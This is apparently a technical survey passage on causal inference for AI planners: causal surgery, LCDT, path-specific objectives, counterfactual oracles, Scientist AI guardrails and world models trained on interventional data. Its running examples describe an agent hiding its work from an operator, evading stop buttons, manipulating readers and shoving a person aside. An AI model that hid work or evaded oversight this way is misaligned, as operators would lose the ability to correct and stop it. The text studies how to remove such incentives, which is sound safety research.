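The experiment that sets X₁ shows how X₂ responds to it. In the experiment that sets X₂, X₁ keeps its natural noise and any correlation between that noise and U_Y. Comparing average outcomes in the two experiments, after adjusting for the response of X₂, isolates the part of the bias that comes from X₁. A similar comparison gives the part that comes from X₂, and subtracting the whole bias leaves f.

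The number of experiments grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas testing every combination would take exponentially many. But the Gaussian assumption restricts the result to continuous variables, so it could apply to an operator who sets a budget or a speed limit, but not to one who presses a stop button.

*Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) instead assumes that the outcome is a sum of contributions, one for each action together with its own confounder, plus noise. These contributions can be nonlinear. The action variables must also cover the same range of values in every experiment, so that information from one experiment carries over to another.

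A stop violates additivity because it takes away 10 units when the work is open and 8 when it is hidden. An additive model gives the −2 in the table of rules above. The planner still makes the right choice with that number, but only because the error happens to make hiding look worse. If nothing justifies an additive form, the builder has to randomise the agent's action and the operator's input together.

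### Whether an agent that influences no one can influence anything

Some combinations can't occur even in an experiment, such as a person steering a burnt kite. The critic of LCDT who gave that example turns it into a general objection to cutting an agent's links to all other agents. Almost any action with consequences changes what other people can do afterwards, if only slightly. An agent that believes it influences nobody should therefore conclude that it influences nothing, which leaves it no reason to prefer one action to another. If it still believes its actions have effects, its beliefs contradict each other, as they do about the kite.

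How much this matters depends on what the surgery holds fixed. The critic accepts that a model can coherently include a person who ignores the agent's action when choosing among the available options, since this assumes only something strange about the person's thinking. But the model can't coherently include a person who still has an option that the action has removed. It can therefore include an operator who stops hidden work, because the operator could press the button without knowing what the agent was doing, but not an operator who steers a burnt kite.

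Defenders of LCDT reply that the cut removes only the influence that passes through other agents' decisions, so the agent doesn't come to believe its actions are useless. It can still affect an outcome by another route, even if that outcome also depends on somebody's decision. In the hidden-work example, an LCDT agent still takes into account that concealment costs 2 units.

They also point out that imitation, the main use of LCDT, doesn't require changing anyone's options, and that the cut is meant to prevent deception rather than guarantee good behaviour. An LCDT agent has no reason to hide its faults during training, so people should be able to see and correct them.

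These replies show that the agent isn't inert, but they leave the contradictory beliefs in place. The critic also warns that, in practice, an agent that disregards its influence on people would accept any amount of harm through that influence for a tiny gain elsewhere. Imitation has a separate problem, because a good simulation of a person may contain parts that count as agents, and the planner would then misjudge the effects of adjusting them.

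The critic suggests adding a node directly after the agent's decision to represent changes to other people's options, and treating this node as another agent's decision. This change would probably remove the contradictions, but the agent would expect many of its actions to do very little and would still ignore harmful side effects.

A builder can apply the critic's distinction to each combination the planner will query. If people could stage the combination, the query has a true answer that an experiment could find. If they couldn't, no data can make the network's prediction right or wrong, and the builder should change the graph or the cut.

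### The response this operator would have given

Up to now, the planning world has drawn the operator's response from a fixed distribution. A designer might instead want the response that this operator would have given, in this case, if the agent had worked openly. The two expected scores for hiding are:

- **Fixed distribution:** Σ_i P0(i) · E[Y | do(hide), do(i)]
- **This operator's response to open work:** E[Y(hide, I(open))]

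I(open) is the input the operator would have given if the agent had worked openly, and Y(hide, I(open)) is the outcome if the agent hides the work but the operator still gives that input. Y(hide, I(open)) is a nested counterfactual because it contains another hypothetical result, I(open).

The difference matters when the operator has reasons for stopping. Return to the operator who stops exactly the faulty tasks. The log fits at least two explanations of how faults affect hidden work:

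- **Faults matter.** A fault costs 5 units whether or not the work is hidden. Hidden work yields 9.5 units on sound tasks and 4.5 on faulty ones, which averages 8.
- **Hidden work is immune.** Hidden work also yields 9.5 units in 70% of tasks and 4.5 in the rest, but for reasons unrelated to the fault. A faulty open task would have yielded only 2 units if the operator had let it run.

| Stops in the planning world | Faults matter: open | Faults matter: hidden | Hidden work is immune: open | Hidden work is immune: hidden |
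|---|---|---|---|---|
| a random 30% of tasks | 5.95 | 5.60 | 5.32 | 5.60 |
| the tasks this operator would have stopped if the work had been open | 7.00 | 6.65 | 7.00 | 5.60 |

If hidden work is immune, the planner hides its work when stops are random and works openly when they follow the operator's judgement. This happens even though every number in the table is exact and x is 0. Random stops don't protect open work against faults, so the planning world removes much of the operator's usefulness along with the motive to evade the operator.

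The nested version requires more knowledge. If the log records the fault Z, the builder can compute the score as

Σ_z P(z) · Σ_i P(i | do(open), z) · E[Y | do(hide), do(i), z]

This still includes the yield of hidden work that the operator stops. It also assumes that, among tasks with the same Z, the operator's response to open work is unrelated to how the hidden work would have turned out. No experiment can check this assumption directly, because no task is both open and hidden.

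### Cutting one path and keeping the others

Nested counterfactuals also arise when designers cut only some of the paths from an action to the outcome. A path-specific effect compares an action a with a default action ā, but lets the change act only along chosen paths. Each blocked arrow carries the value its source would have had under ā.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, explain when experiments can determine such an effect. Let X be the action and Y the outcome. The effect is unidentifiable if some variable W has all three of these:

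- an unblocked path from X to W
- an unblocked path from W to Y
- a blocked path from W to Y

If the graph has no hidden common causes, the effect is identifiable whenever there is no such W. With hidden common causes, it may not be identifiable even then.

Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which affects survival directly and can also cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival directly and leads to treatment with antibiotics, which also affect survival. Headaches affect survival only by leading patients to take painkillers.

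Suppose researchers want to know the effect of AZT on survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had not received AZT. Pneumonia is then a W. The direct path from pneumonia to survival must use each patient's pneumonia status with AZT, while the path through antibiotics must use the status the patient would have had without AZT. The researchers would have to know how often the same patient gets pneumonia under one treatment but not the other, and no trial observes both. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

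The same problem arises when a planner looks more than one step ahead. Suppose the agent's first action heats a machine. The temperature affects the output and appears on a gauge that the operator watches. The designers want the heat to count towards the output but want the operator to respond as if the agent had taken the default action. Temperature then plays the role of W. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments can't identify their path-specific objective beyond a single time step without further assumptions. A simulator can supply these assumptions, since its designers can rerun the same case with the same random inputs.

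*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows how to define such effects without nested counterfactuals, so that future randomised trials could test them. It splits a treatment into components that an experimenter could set separately. In the hidden-work example, the components would be how the agent does the task and what the operator sees. Operators who agreed to such a trial could watch a display of open work while the agent used the hidden method. Their stops would provide data on the missing combination.

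The paper proves that this approach remains closely connected to the nested one except where the graph contains a "recanting witness". W is usually called this because it has to take one value along one path and a different value along another.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the counterfactual with a forecast that doesn't depend on the agent's action. They suggest using the present value of the delicate part of the world, simulating how it would develop under a trusted default policy, or writing a rule for how it usually develops. They consider the simulation the most principled choice if the simulator is good enough.

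In their small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can shove the person into a river. An ordinary agent shoves the person and takes the short way. In the edited model, the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so the short way gives nothing and the agent goes the long way.

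The planner here queries the model about a person who has been shoved but is still on the path, which never happens. It can still get the right answer because the records can include attempts to pass someone who hasn't been shoved. This assumes that only the person's position matters, not how they got there. The hidden-work planner makes a similar assumption if it applies the effect of a stop in open work to hidden work.

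The agent has no incentive to shove the person. But if it takes random actions 10% of the time, it sometimes shoves them by accident and then uses the short way, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. With each of the three forecasts, users' preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training. The method reduced accuracy only a little and lengthened training by less than 15%. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two forecasts.

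Preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one showed users the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it when the agent isn't trying to change it. They see no general way to prove stability. A planner that uses this kind of surgery could still reduce an operator's vigilance as a side effect of carrying out its task.

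### What would have happened in one particular case

A network could help with nested questions if it could predict how a particular recorded case would have gone under a different action. *Counterfactual World Models*, published in November 2026, proves that training on recorded transitions alone can't give a network this ability, no matter how much data there is or how large the network is.

The proof builds on a simple example. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1. Action a always gives the outcome U. In one world, action a′ also gives U, and in another it gives 1 − U. Either action produces uniformly distributed outcomes in both worlds, so the two worlds produce the same records and the same experimental results. But if action a gave 0.9 in a particular case, action a′ would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

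A generative model that produces outcomes from random noise has the same problem. A user could find the noise value that matches the recorded outcome and feed it in again with another action. But the theorem shows that relabelling the noise separately for each action can change the resulting answers about individual cases without changing any of the model's predictions. A perfect fit to the data therefore doesn't establish which labelling is right.

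Physics can supply the missing link. Suppose a boat chooses a heading and an unseen current pushes it off course. The paper estimates where the boat would have ended up on another heading by adding the predicted difference between the headings to the recorded outcome:

estimate for a′ = recorded outcome + prediction for a′ − prediction for a

The recorded outcome already includes the effect of that day's current. The estimate is exact if the predictions are exact and the action and the disturbance contribute separately to the outcome. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, each can change the other's effect only by first moving the boat, so the error is small over short transitions. As the transition's duration h shrinks, the error as a share of the disturbance's variance falls in proportion to h².

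The correction needs no extra training. On four simulated tasks with image input, it raised the share of variance in the true counterfactual outcomes that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor with access to the true simulator, but not to the recorded outcome, explained about 50%. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the corrected model explained 90–94% when trained on sixteen times as much data.

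Another test in the paper was to find an action that would have reached a given goal in the case just observed. With the correction, the planner found one in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the outcome. Over three successive steps, the correction helped only if the same disturbance persisted.

The correction fails where the action and the disturbance interact strongly, such as when objects may or may not touch, or when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command. In one test with a fault that scaled the command, the corrected predictions explained at most 11% of the variance, while the uncorrected ones explained 41–42%. Ordinary records can reveal some strong interactions but can't prove that an interaction is weak.

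The correction works especially badly for stop buttons, because a stop scales the output to zero. The average predictions are 7 for open work and 8 for hidden work. An open task that the operator stopped yielded 0, so the correction gives an estimate of 0 + 8 − 7 = 1 for the same task if the agent had hidden it. An open task that ran to the end yielded 10, so the estimate is 11. If hidden tasks always yield 8, both estimates are wrong, although their average over all tasks is exactly 8.

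Video models for driving can lose important information when they make predictions without using the recorded outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tests the common claim that such models can show what would have happened if a car had driven differently. The model usually receives the video up to some moment and a new trajectory, but not the rest of the recording. If a car came out of a side street after that moment, the model's input doesn't include it.

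Zhang and colleagues built 186 cases in a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different trajectory. They scored each prediction on a scale where 0 means it matched a rerun without the event and 1 means it matched the true rerun. Two existing models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, depending on the model and the measure of image similarity. Zhang and colleagues then estimated the distance of each point in the rest of the recording, redrew the scene from the new camera position, and had the same models fill in the gaps. The scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. Most of the gain came from the redrawn evidence, and the models' additions mainly improved the image.

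The other vehicles in these tests follow a script, so they don't respond to the change of trajectory. Zhang and colleagues justify this by limiting the predictions to one second, which gives other drivers little time to react. An operator who supervises an agent for hours has plenty of time to react, so a recording of the operator's behaviour wouldn't show how the operator would have responded to a different action. But a planner that holds the operator's response fixed only needs the outcome of the new action combined with the old response, which a simulator could produce by replaying the recorded stops while the agent does something else.

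## Collecting data and training the network so that it answers interventional questions

When the records aren't enough to answer a planner's question, the builder needs another source of information. Better logs are sometimes enough. Otherwise, someone has to choose actions at random, set up the planning world in reality, or run the missing cases in a simulator. The table lists the methods roughly from least to most expensive.

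| Method | What it secures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log the policy's inputs and the probability of each choice | the effects of actions that the policy chose partly by chance | storage |
| Choose some actions at random | the effects of those actions, whatever the log omits | worse actions, and sometimes harm |
| Override the old policy now and then, and reuse its log | the same effects from fewer trials | keeping the old policy running |
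| Stage the planning world occasionally | the planner's own question, if people can create that world | going without the agent's output on those occasions |
| Let the network act while an expert corrects it | predictions that don't mistake the network's own actions for evidence | the expert's time, and the mistakes of a half-trained agent |
| Run two actions from the same starting point in a simulator | the difference that the action makes | an accurate simulator |

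### Logging the probability of each choice

The easiest precaution is to save every input the policy used to choose each action. In the original machine example, that means the sensor reading. If that is impractical, an alternative is to save only the probability the policy assigned to the action it took.

Suppose the machine's old policy was a program that read the sensor and then drew a random number, and that the log kept the probability of the chosen speed but not the reading. The 420 successful fast batches then split into 405 with a recorded probability of 0.9 and 15 with a recorded probability of 0.1. Dividing each success by its probability gives the interventional success rates:

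fast: (405/0.9 + 15/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.60

slow: (40/0.1 + 270/0.9) / 1,000 = 0.70

This method, called inverse probability weighting, works because a fast batch that had only a 10% chance of running fast represents ten batches in the same situation, nine of which ran slow.

The large weights make the result noisy. With 1,000 batches, the estimated difference between the speeds has a standard error of about 0.08. Sorting the batches into groups by recorded probability and applying the back-door formula to the groups reduces the standard error to 0.045, the same as using the sensor reading itself.

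Neither calculation helps if the policy was deterministic, because weighting can't replace data from batches the policy never ran. Human operators can't state the probabilities of their choices. But if the policy was a program and its inputs still exist, the builder can rerun the old code to work out the probabilities afterwards.

### Choosing some actions at random

If nobody knows what the old policy reacted to, the factory can choose the speed of some batches by coin toss. The machine's condition does not influence the speed of those batches, so their success rates are interventional even though the log omits the sensor.

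The number of batches this takes follows from the standard error. With n randomised batches at each speed, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.7 × 0.3/n) = √(0.45/n)

The true difference of 0.10 equals two standard errors when √(0.45/n) = 0.05, which gives n = 180. The factory therefore needs 360 randomised batches, which means running 3,600 batches in all if it randomises one in ten.

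The better speed will have the higher measured success rate in about 98 of 100 trials of this size. But the measured difference will be smaller than two standard errors in about half of such trials, so a builder who wants a clear result four times out of five needs roughly twice as many batches. The number of batches needed also grows quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting a difference of 0.01 between similar success rates would take about 18,000 batches at each speed.

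The trial loses only about 29 successful batches, because randomised batches succeed 65% of the time, compared with 73% under the old policy. The people running the machine have to treat randomised batches like any others. If they know which batches are in the trial and watch those more closely, the trial measures the success rate of closely watched batches rather than batches run as usual.

The builder can tolerate a spoiled batch, but not every random action. An agent that randomised its dealings with its operator would sometimes send the persuasive memo or hide its work. The surgery is meant to make these actions unattractive, and a well-behaved agent's records contain few of them. The builder can restrict the coin toss to a list of acceptable actions, but the new data then cover only that list. The planner should therefore choose from the same list, because an error in an action's predicted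 score does no harm if the planner can't select that action.

### Reusing the old records

If the old policy is still available, the factory needs to randomise only some batches. Before each batch, it records the speed the old policy selects. It usually runs the batch at that speed, but occasionally chooses the speed by coin toss instead.

The existing log already shows how batches turn out when the machine runs at the speed the old policy chose. Only the overrides can show what happens at the other speed:

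| Old policy's choice | Success rate if run fast | Success rate if run slow |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.84 (log) | 0.78 (overrides) |
| slow | 0.36 (overrides) | 0.62 (log) |
| average, with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If the log is large, its two rates add almost nothing to the error, so about 40 overrides in each direction are enough to separate 0.60 from 0.70 by two standard errors. The factory tosses a coin on one batch in ten, and half the tosses agree with the old policy, so it collects these overrides after about 1,600 batches instead of 3,600.

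The table also shows that the old policy's choice is a useful input to the planner. Fast is better when the old policy chooses fast, and slow is better when it chooses slow. Following the old policy succeeds 73% of the time, compared with 70% for always running slow, because its choice carries information from the unlogged sensor.

If nobody recorded what the old policy would have done during the trial, the confounded log still rules out some answers. For example, do(fast) must succeed at least 42% of the time, because 42% of all logged batches ran fast and succeeded. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse et al., 2021) builds on this idea in a method for tasks with several steps. The method fits a single model with a hidden variable to both observational and interventional records, and lets that variable influence the action only in the observational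 ones. The paper proves that a large set of observational records improves the guarantees on what the model learns, whatever policy produced those records. Each record must be labelled as observational or interventional, because otherwise the confounded records bias the estimates, as they did when the factory pooled its data.

### Staging the planning world

Randomising the agent's ordinary actions doesn't answer a question about a world in which nobody reads the agent's output. For that, the designers can create such a world from time to time. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that works in this way:

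1. The oracle commits itself to an answer.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer before anybody reads it.
3. If the device erases the answer, people wait for the outcome and score the oracle on how well the answer predicted it.
4. If the device keeps the answer, people read and use it, and the oracle receives no score.

An answer can't earn a higher score by influencing its readers, because the oracle is scored only when nobody reads the answer. The procedure also makes the question identifiable. The device erases some answers, so there is coverage, and it does so regardless of the situation, so there is no confounding. An erased answer is also exactly the condition that holds in the planning world. The blank-screen probability that Holtman's version of the oracle needs is therefore the frequency of the outcome among similar cases in which the device erased the answer.

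Without any erasures, the question may have no determinate answer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", which explains data and answers questions without pursuing goals. They suggest asking it what would happen if its output had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted the output immediately. They warn that if this condition is impossible given the training data, a hidden goal inside the system could determine which answer people see. A conditional probability is the probability that the condition and the event both occur, divided by the probability of the condition. An impossible condition makes this zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. They therefore propose rejecting questions whose condition is impossible or extremely unlikely. Real erasures prevent the problem by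 giving the condition a probability above zero.

If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle receives one score for every hundred questions, and people go without the erased answer even if it would have warned them of a disaster. When a question covers a period long enough for the oracle to answer ten times, all ten answers must be blank. If the device erased each answer independently with a probability of one in ten, this would happen once in ten billion periods, so the device has to erase answers in blocks.

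Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the erased-answer question assumes nobody reads the oracle's answer, although people ask an oracle because they intend to read it. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Without any forecast, the chance is 0.40. If she and her investors read "0.40", they lose some confidence and the chance falls to about 0.31. An oracle trained on erased answers will report 0.40, which is correct only until they read it.

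How much this matters depends on the purpose. The designers chose the edited world to remove a motive, so 0.40 correctly answers the question they meant to ask. The founder wants a forecast, and as a forecast 0.40 is wrong by however much her reaction changes the outcome, an error that a weather forecast doesn't have.

Staging also requires a planning world that people can safely create. This excludes work that continues after someone presses the stop button, except in a simulator, and it excludes the burnt kite case entirely.

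### Letting the network act while an expert corrects it

The methods so far change the training data. *Shaking the foundations* describes counterfactual teaching, which also changes the error signals used to train the network. This method addresses the self-delusion in which a model of an expert used its own guess about the prize as if it were fact.

Suppose the machine now stays in the same condition for a whole shift. An expert reads the sensor and follows the old rule, running fast with probability 0.9 in good condition and 0.1 in bad. The network sees only speeds and outcomes. For each batch, training goes through these steps:

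1. The network predicts which speed the expert would choose.
2. It draws a speed at random from its own prediction.
3. The expert, who knows the sensor reading, names the speed they would have chosen. The network's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that speed.
4. The training program discards the expert's choice. The history that the network receives as input contains only the speed that the network drew.
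5. The network predicts whether a batch at that speed will succeed. The machine runs the batch, and the outcome gives an ordinary prediction loss.

The correction in step 3 is the "counterfactual" signal because it concerns an action that nobody carries out. The outcome in step 5 gives the "factual" signal.

Take a shift in which the network ran its first batch fast and the batch failed. A network trained only on the expert's records treats the fast speed as a sign that the sensor showed good condition. The network trained by counterfactual teaching has seen many shifts in which it drew the fast speed itself, without knowing the condition. Their predictions for the next batch differ widely:

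| Prediction after one failed fast batch | Trained on the expert's records | Trained by counterfactual teaching |
|---|---|---|
| the machine is in good condition | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| the expert would now choose fast | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| the next batch succeeds if run fast | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| the next batch succeeds if run slow | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first row is a probability derived from the networks' other predictions, not a direct output. A planner that uses the records would run fast again, expecting 85% success and getting 38%. The other planner would switch to slow.

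The method works because the actions the network samples carry no information about the condition beyond what the history already contains, so the best possible prediction treats them as interventions. *Shaking the foundations* proves this for predictions of the expert's action, assuming that the network can represent the optimal solution. Outcome predictions are more useful to a planner with its own reward function. They are trained with an ordinary loss, but they also become interventional because the network sampled the actions that produced the outcomes.

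DAgger, an older imitation method, also collects corrections from an expert in situations the learner has reached. These corrections are meant to reduce errors in situations that the expert's own records rarely cover, so DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But when there is a hidden variable, the corrections remain necessary however good the learner becomes.

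Live experts are expensive, but recordings can't replace them. If the network draws "slow" and the recorded expert ran the machine fast, the recording doesn't show what would have happened at the slow speed. Using another recording that starts with a slow batch doesn't help, because the machine may have been in a different condition during that shift. This problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of speeds and outcomes. In 2021, *Shaking the foundations* called learning from demonstrations alone an open problem and concluded that it would require assumptions about the hidden variable.

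The network also learns to answer only questions in which it sets every past action and observes everything else. It receives an operator's approval or stop command as an observation, so counterfactual teaching doesn't provide the joint prediction P(Y | do(a), do(i)) that a planner needs when it sets both its own action and the operator's input. For practical purposes, *Shaking the foundations* recommends treating an observed value and the same value set by intervention as two different symbols, each with its own training signal. A history of three yes-or-no variables then has 64 possible forms instead of 8. At a minimum, the network's input has to mark who chose each action.

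### Training on the difference between two actions

A simulator can rerun the same case with a different action. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (August 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues use this to train a world model that generates video of a robot's future from its current view and a sequence of commands.

They first measured the problem in six existing models, using 1,750 command sequences on 50 simulated tasks. They replayed each sequence in the simulator from the same starting state and compared the path of the robot's hands or grippers in the generated video with the true path. When the models had trained only on expert demonstrations, all six made larger errors on commands that an expert would not have given. Some of the bad videos were visibly broken. Others showed the robot making a different movement from the one commanded, which is more dangerous for a planner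 because nothing in the video looks wrong.

The WorldSync training method widens the range of actions in the data. It adds slightly altered expert commands, expert commands replayed from other starting states, actions chosen by learned policies, and samples from the whole range of feasible actions. It also adds two training signals. One requires the network's internal video features to predict how the robot's arms will move. The other, "intervention-effect supervision", compares pairs of runs that share a starting view and an instruction but have different actions.

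The video generator starts from random noise ε and learns to output a direction v that leads from the true video x to the noise, v = ε − x. (The videos are in a compressed form.) For a pair of runs, the network receives the same noise twice, once with each action. The noise cancels when we subtract the outputs, so the difference between them should equal the difference between the true videos. The loss penalises any discrepancy:

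L = ‖(v_A − v_B) − (x_B − x_A)‖²

A network that ignores the action gives the same output for both actions in a pair, so its loss on that pair is the full squared difference between the two futures. Ordinary training also penalises ignoring the action, but less directly, because much of a video is background that looks the same whatever the robot does.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on ten tasks. In the table, the path error combines position and rotation errors, and the other column adds a fixed penalty for visibly broken videos.

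| Training | Path error | Error including the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| expert demonstrations only | 0.0314 | 0.0352 |
| wider range of actions | 0.0204 | 0.0264 |
| wider range, with intervention-effect supervision | 0.0176 | 0.0214 |
| wider range, with supervision of the arm movements | 0.0172 | 0.0232 |
| wider range, with both signals | 0.0138 | 0.0193 |

The wider data account for more than half of the total reduction in path error, and widening the data also improved all six existing models. We would expect this from identifiability. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the ordinary loss and the loss on pairs would lead to the same predicted differences. The loss on pairs helps the network use the action information better when data and training time are limited, but it can't determine the effect of an action when the data don't identify that effect.

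Chen and colleagues also improved robot policies through practice in the world model, and compared WorldSync with CtrlWorld, an existing model trained on expert data. On four real-robot tasks with 25 trials each, policies trained with WorldSync succeeded more often, in 68%, 60%, 96% and 88% of trials, compared with 56%, 40%, 84% and 64% for those trained with CtrlWorld. The 12-point differences on the first and third tasks are only three trials each. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the wider data from that of the new training signals.

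For a causal-surgery planner, paired runs could vary the operator's input too. In the hidden-work example, a simulator could start from the same task each time and run open and hidden work, each with and without a stop. This would supply the combination missing from the records. But if the effect of a stop depends on what people do next, the accuracy of the result depends on how realistically the simulated people behave.

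### Treating the deployed answer as something set from outside

The Scientist AI programme makes the distinction between seeing and setting a requirement on the predictor's answers about itself. In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the predictor Q estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which results from starting with a prior over causal models and updating on a fixed set of data. The answer that people eventually see is a separate variable, Q̃. The predictor must answer questions of the form

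Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q))

This is the probability of y, given x, if the system's published answer to another question were set to q. The requirement also restricts training. The predictor may forecast the consequences of publishing an answer, but no learning signal from those consequences may pass back through the published answer.

Bengio and colleagues suggest two ways to train a predictor to answer interventional questions. Training can include statements written with the do-operator, such as ones generated from small causal graphs. Designers can also set up harmless situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and add the results to the data. They say the predictor should learn that setting a published answer may change the probabilities of later events but not of earlier ones. A tester could check this on the factory by setting tomorrow's published forecast to 0.9. If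 that changes the predictor's estimate of yesterday's sensor reading, the predictor is treating its own output as evidence.

The paper requires this behaviour but doesn't prove that training produces it. Its formal language doesn't include do-expressions, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work. They also assume that the trained predictor converges on the posterior for the questions it will be asked in use.

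Even a perfect match with the posterior would not make an unidentifiable question identifiable. The two factories have identical logs, so the log can't shift the weight that the prior gives each one. If the prior weights them equally, the posterior predicts a success rate of (0.60 + 0.84)/2 = 0.72 for fast and (0.70 + 0.62)/2 = 0.66 for slow. These are the only correct predictions under that prior, but the choice between the speeds depends on the prior. If the original factory had 80% of the weight, slow would have the higher predicted success rate.

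The paper's main theorem concerns a different risk, that training produces a predictor which systematically underestimates harm. A program around the predictor, the guardrail, compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if it publishes an answer with the chance if it publishes nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if its use behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm above a set limit, as judged by the posterior. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can raise the share within a group. Then, at every stage of training,

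P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a thousand. The proof is short. It bounds the share in each group and adds up the groups. Showing that C and R are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because sustained harm would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They don't prove either claim, and they say that neither number can be computed directly in practice. The bound also doesn't cover harm from mistakes due to missing data, including those caused by confounded records.

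The do-questions have a further use when an answer affects its own truth. The program that publishes answers looks for a value q that stays correct after people read it:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

For Heitzig's founder, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all satisfy this equation, so something has to choose among them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the surrounding program, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig would rather remove the choice by publishing a range, fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. If the reaction to a range always lies between the reactions to the single numbers in it, his rule gives the founder the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Its endpoints are her chance without a forecast and the value she would reach by asking again and again.

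Both approaches need the predictor to estimate accurately how people would react to answers that the system has never published. Heitzig lists this as an open question, because outcomes are observed only for the published answer. As with the bank's predictions, small random changes to the published answers would provide some of the missing data, but the system would sometimes give people a number other than the one it ranks best.

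## Whether broad pretraining can replace interventional data

Randomised actions, erased answers and expert corrections all have drawbacks. A builder may hope to avoid them by starting from a network already trained on a huge and varied collection of text, video or simulated data. This collection covers far more than one factory's log, and some of it might contain the missing answers.

### Experiments in the training data

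Text and video are observational only in that the network did not choose the actions in them. Much of this material shows or describes people setting variables, from clinical trials to repair videos. Suppose a maintenance journal reports that engineers chose the speed of 400 batches by coin toss, and that 120 of 200 fast batches and 140 of 200 slow ones succeeded. A network trained on this report could predict success rates of 0.60 at fast speed and 0.70 at slow speed for machines of the same type, even though the rates in the factory's own log are 0.84 and 0.62. Text also records why people acted, so a note such as "ran it fast because the sensor reading was good" reveals a confounder that the log omits.

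How much this helps depends on how closely the reported experiment resembles the planner's query and whether the network gives the experiment more weight than casual remarks that fast batches nearly always succeed. People also rarely try some of the interventions in a planner's queries. For example, a corpus is unlikely to contain trials in which an agent hid its work and an operator stopped it anyway.

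A network can also learn how to experiment from records of experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network to imitate an expert. Each episode had five variables linked by a new causal graph. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the results, and chose the action that would most raise a named variable. In the training graphs, variable D never influenced variable E, although the two could be correlated. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value.

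The network had learned a method for finding effects, but it still had to experiment in each new graph to find the effects there, because observing alone was not enough. In a causal-surgery planner, something would still have to try the actions in question, including those the surgery is meant to discourage, such as writing the persuasive memo.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. Given a prompt with a few example experiments and explanations, it applied the same strategies to new cases. In another task, written explanations allowed networks to generalise correctly even from perfectly confounded training data, because the explanations supplied information missing from the records of actions and outcomes.

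### Agents that adapt to every change

Another argument is that if a system keeps making good decisions when its environment changes, it can hardly be relying on correlations alone. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, for an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility function.

They consider a large set of changes to the environment, called local interventions. Each replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, such as a constant, and the set includes random mixtures of these. The theorem states that, for almost all tasks, the agent's optimal policies under all these changes determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. It has three main assumptions:

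- The variables have finitely many values and include every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The decision affects the utility directly, and not by changing the environment.

Suppose an agent chooses the machine's speed without seeing the sensor, and its utility is the known success rate for each speed and condition. Fast is the better choice if the chance of good condition is above 0.75. Engineers now put the machine in good condition before a random share q of batches and tell the agent what q is. If θ is the usual chance of good condition, an optimal agent switches from slow to fast when

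q + (1 − q)θ = 0.75

If the agent switches at q = 0.5, we can conclude that θ = 0.5. The proof uses such switching points from many mixtures of interventions to derive the whole causal model.

If the agent's expected utility can be up to δ below the optimum, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is sufficient for good decisions after such changes.

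In the example, the known utility function already included the effect of speed, and the agent's behaviour revealed only how often the machine was in good condition. A planner mainly needs to know how its action changes the next state, but the third assumption excludes such effects. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to these cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, makes that extension.

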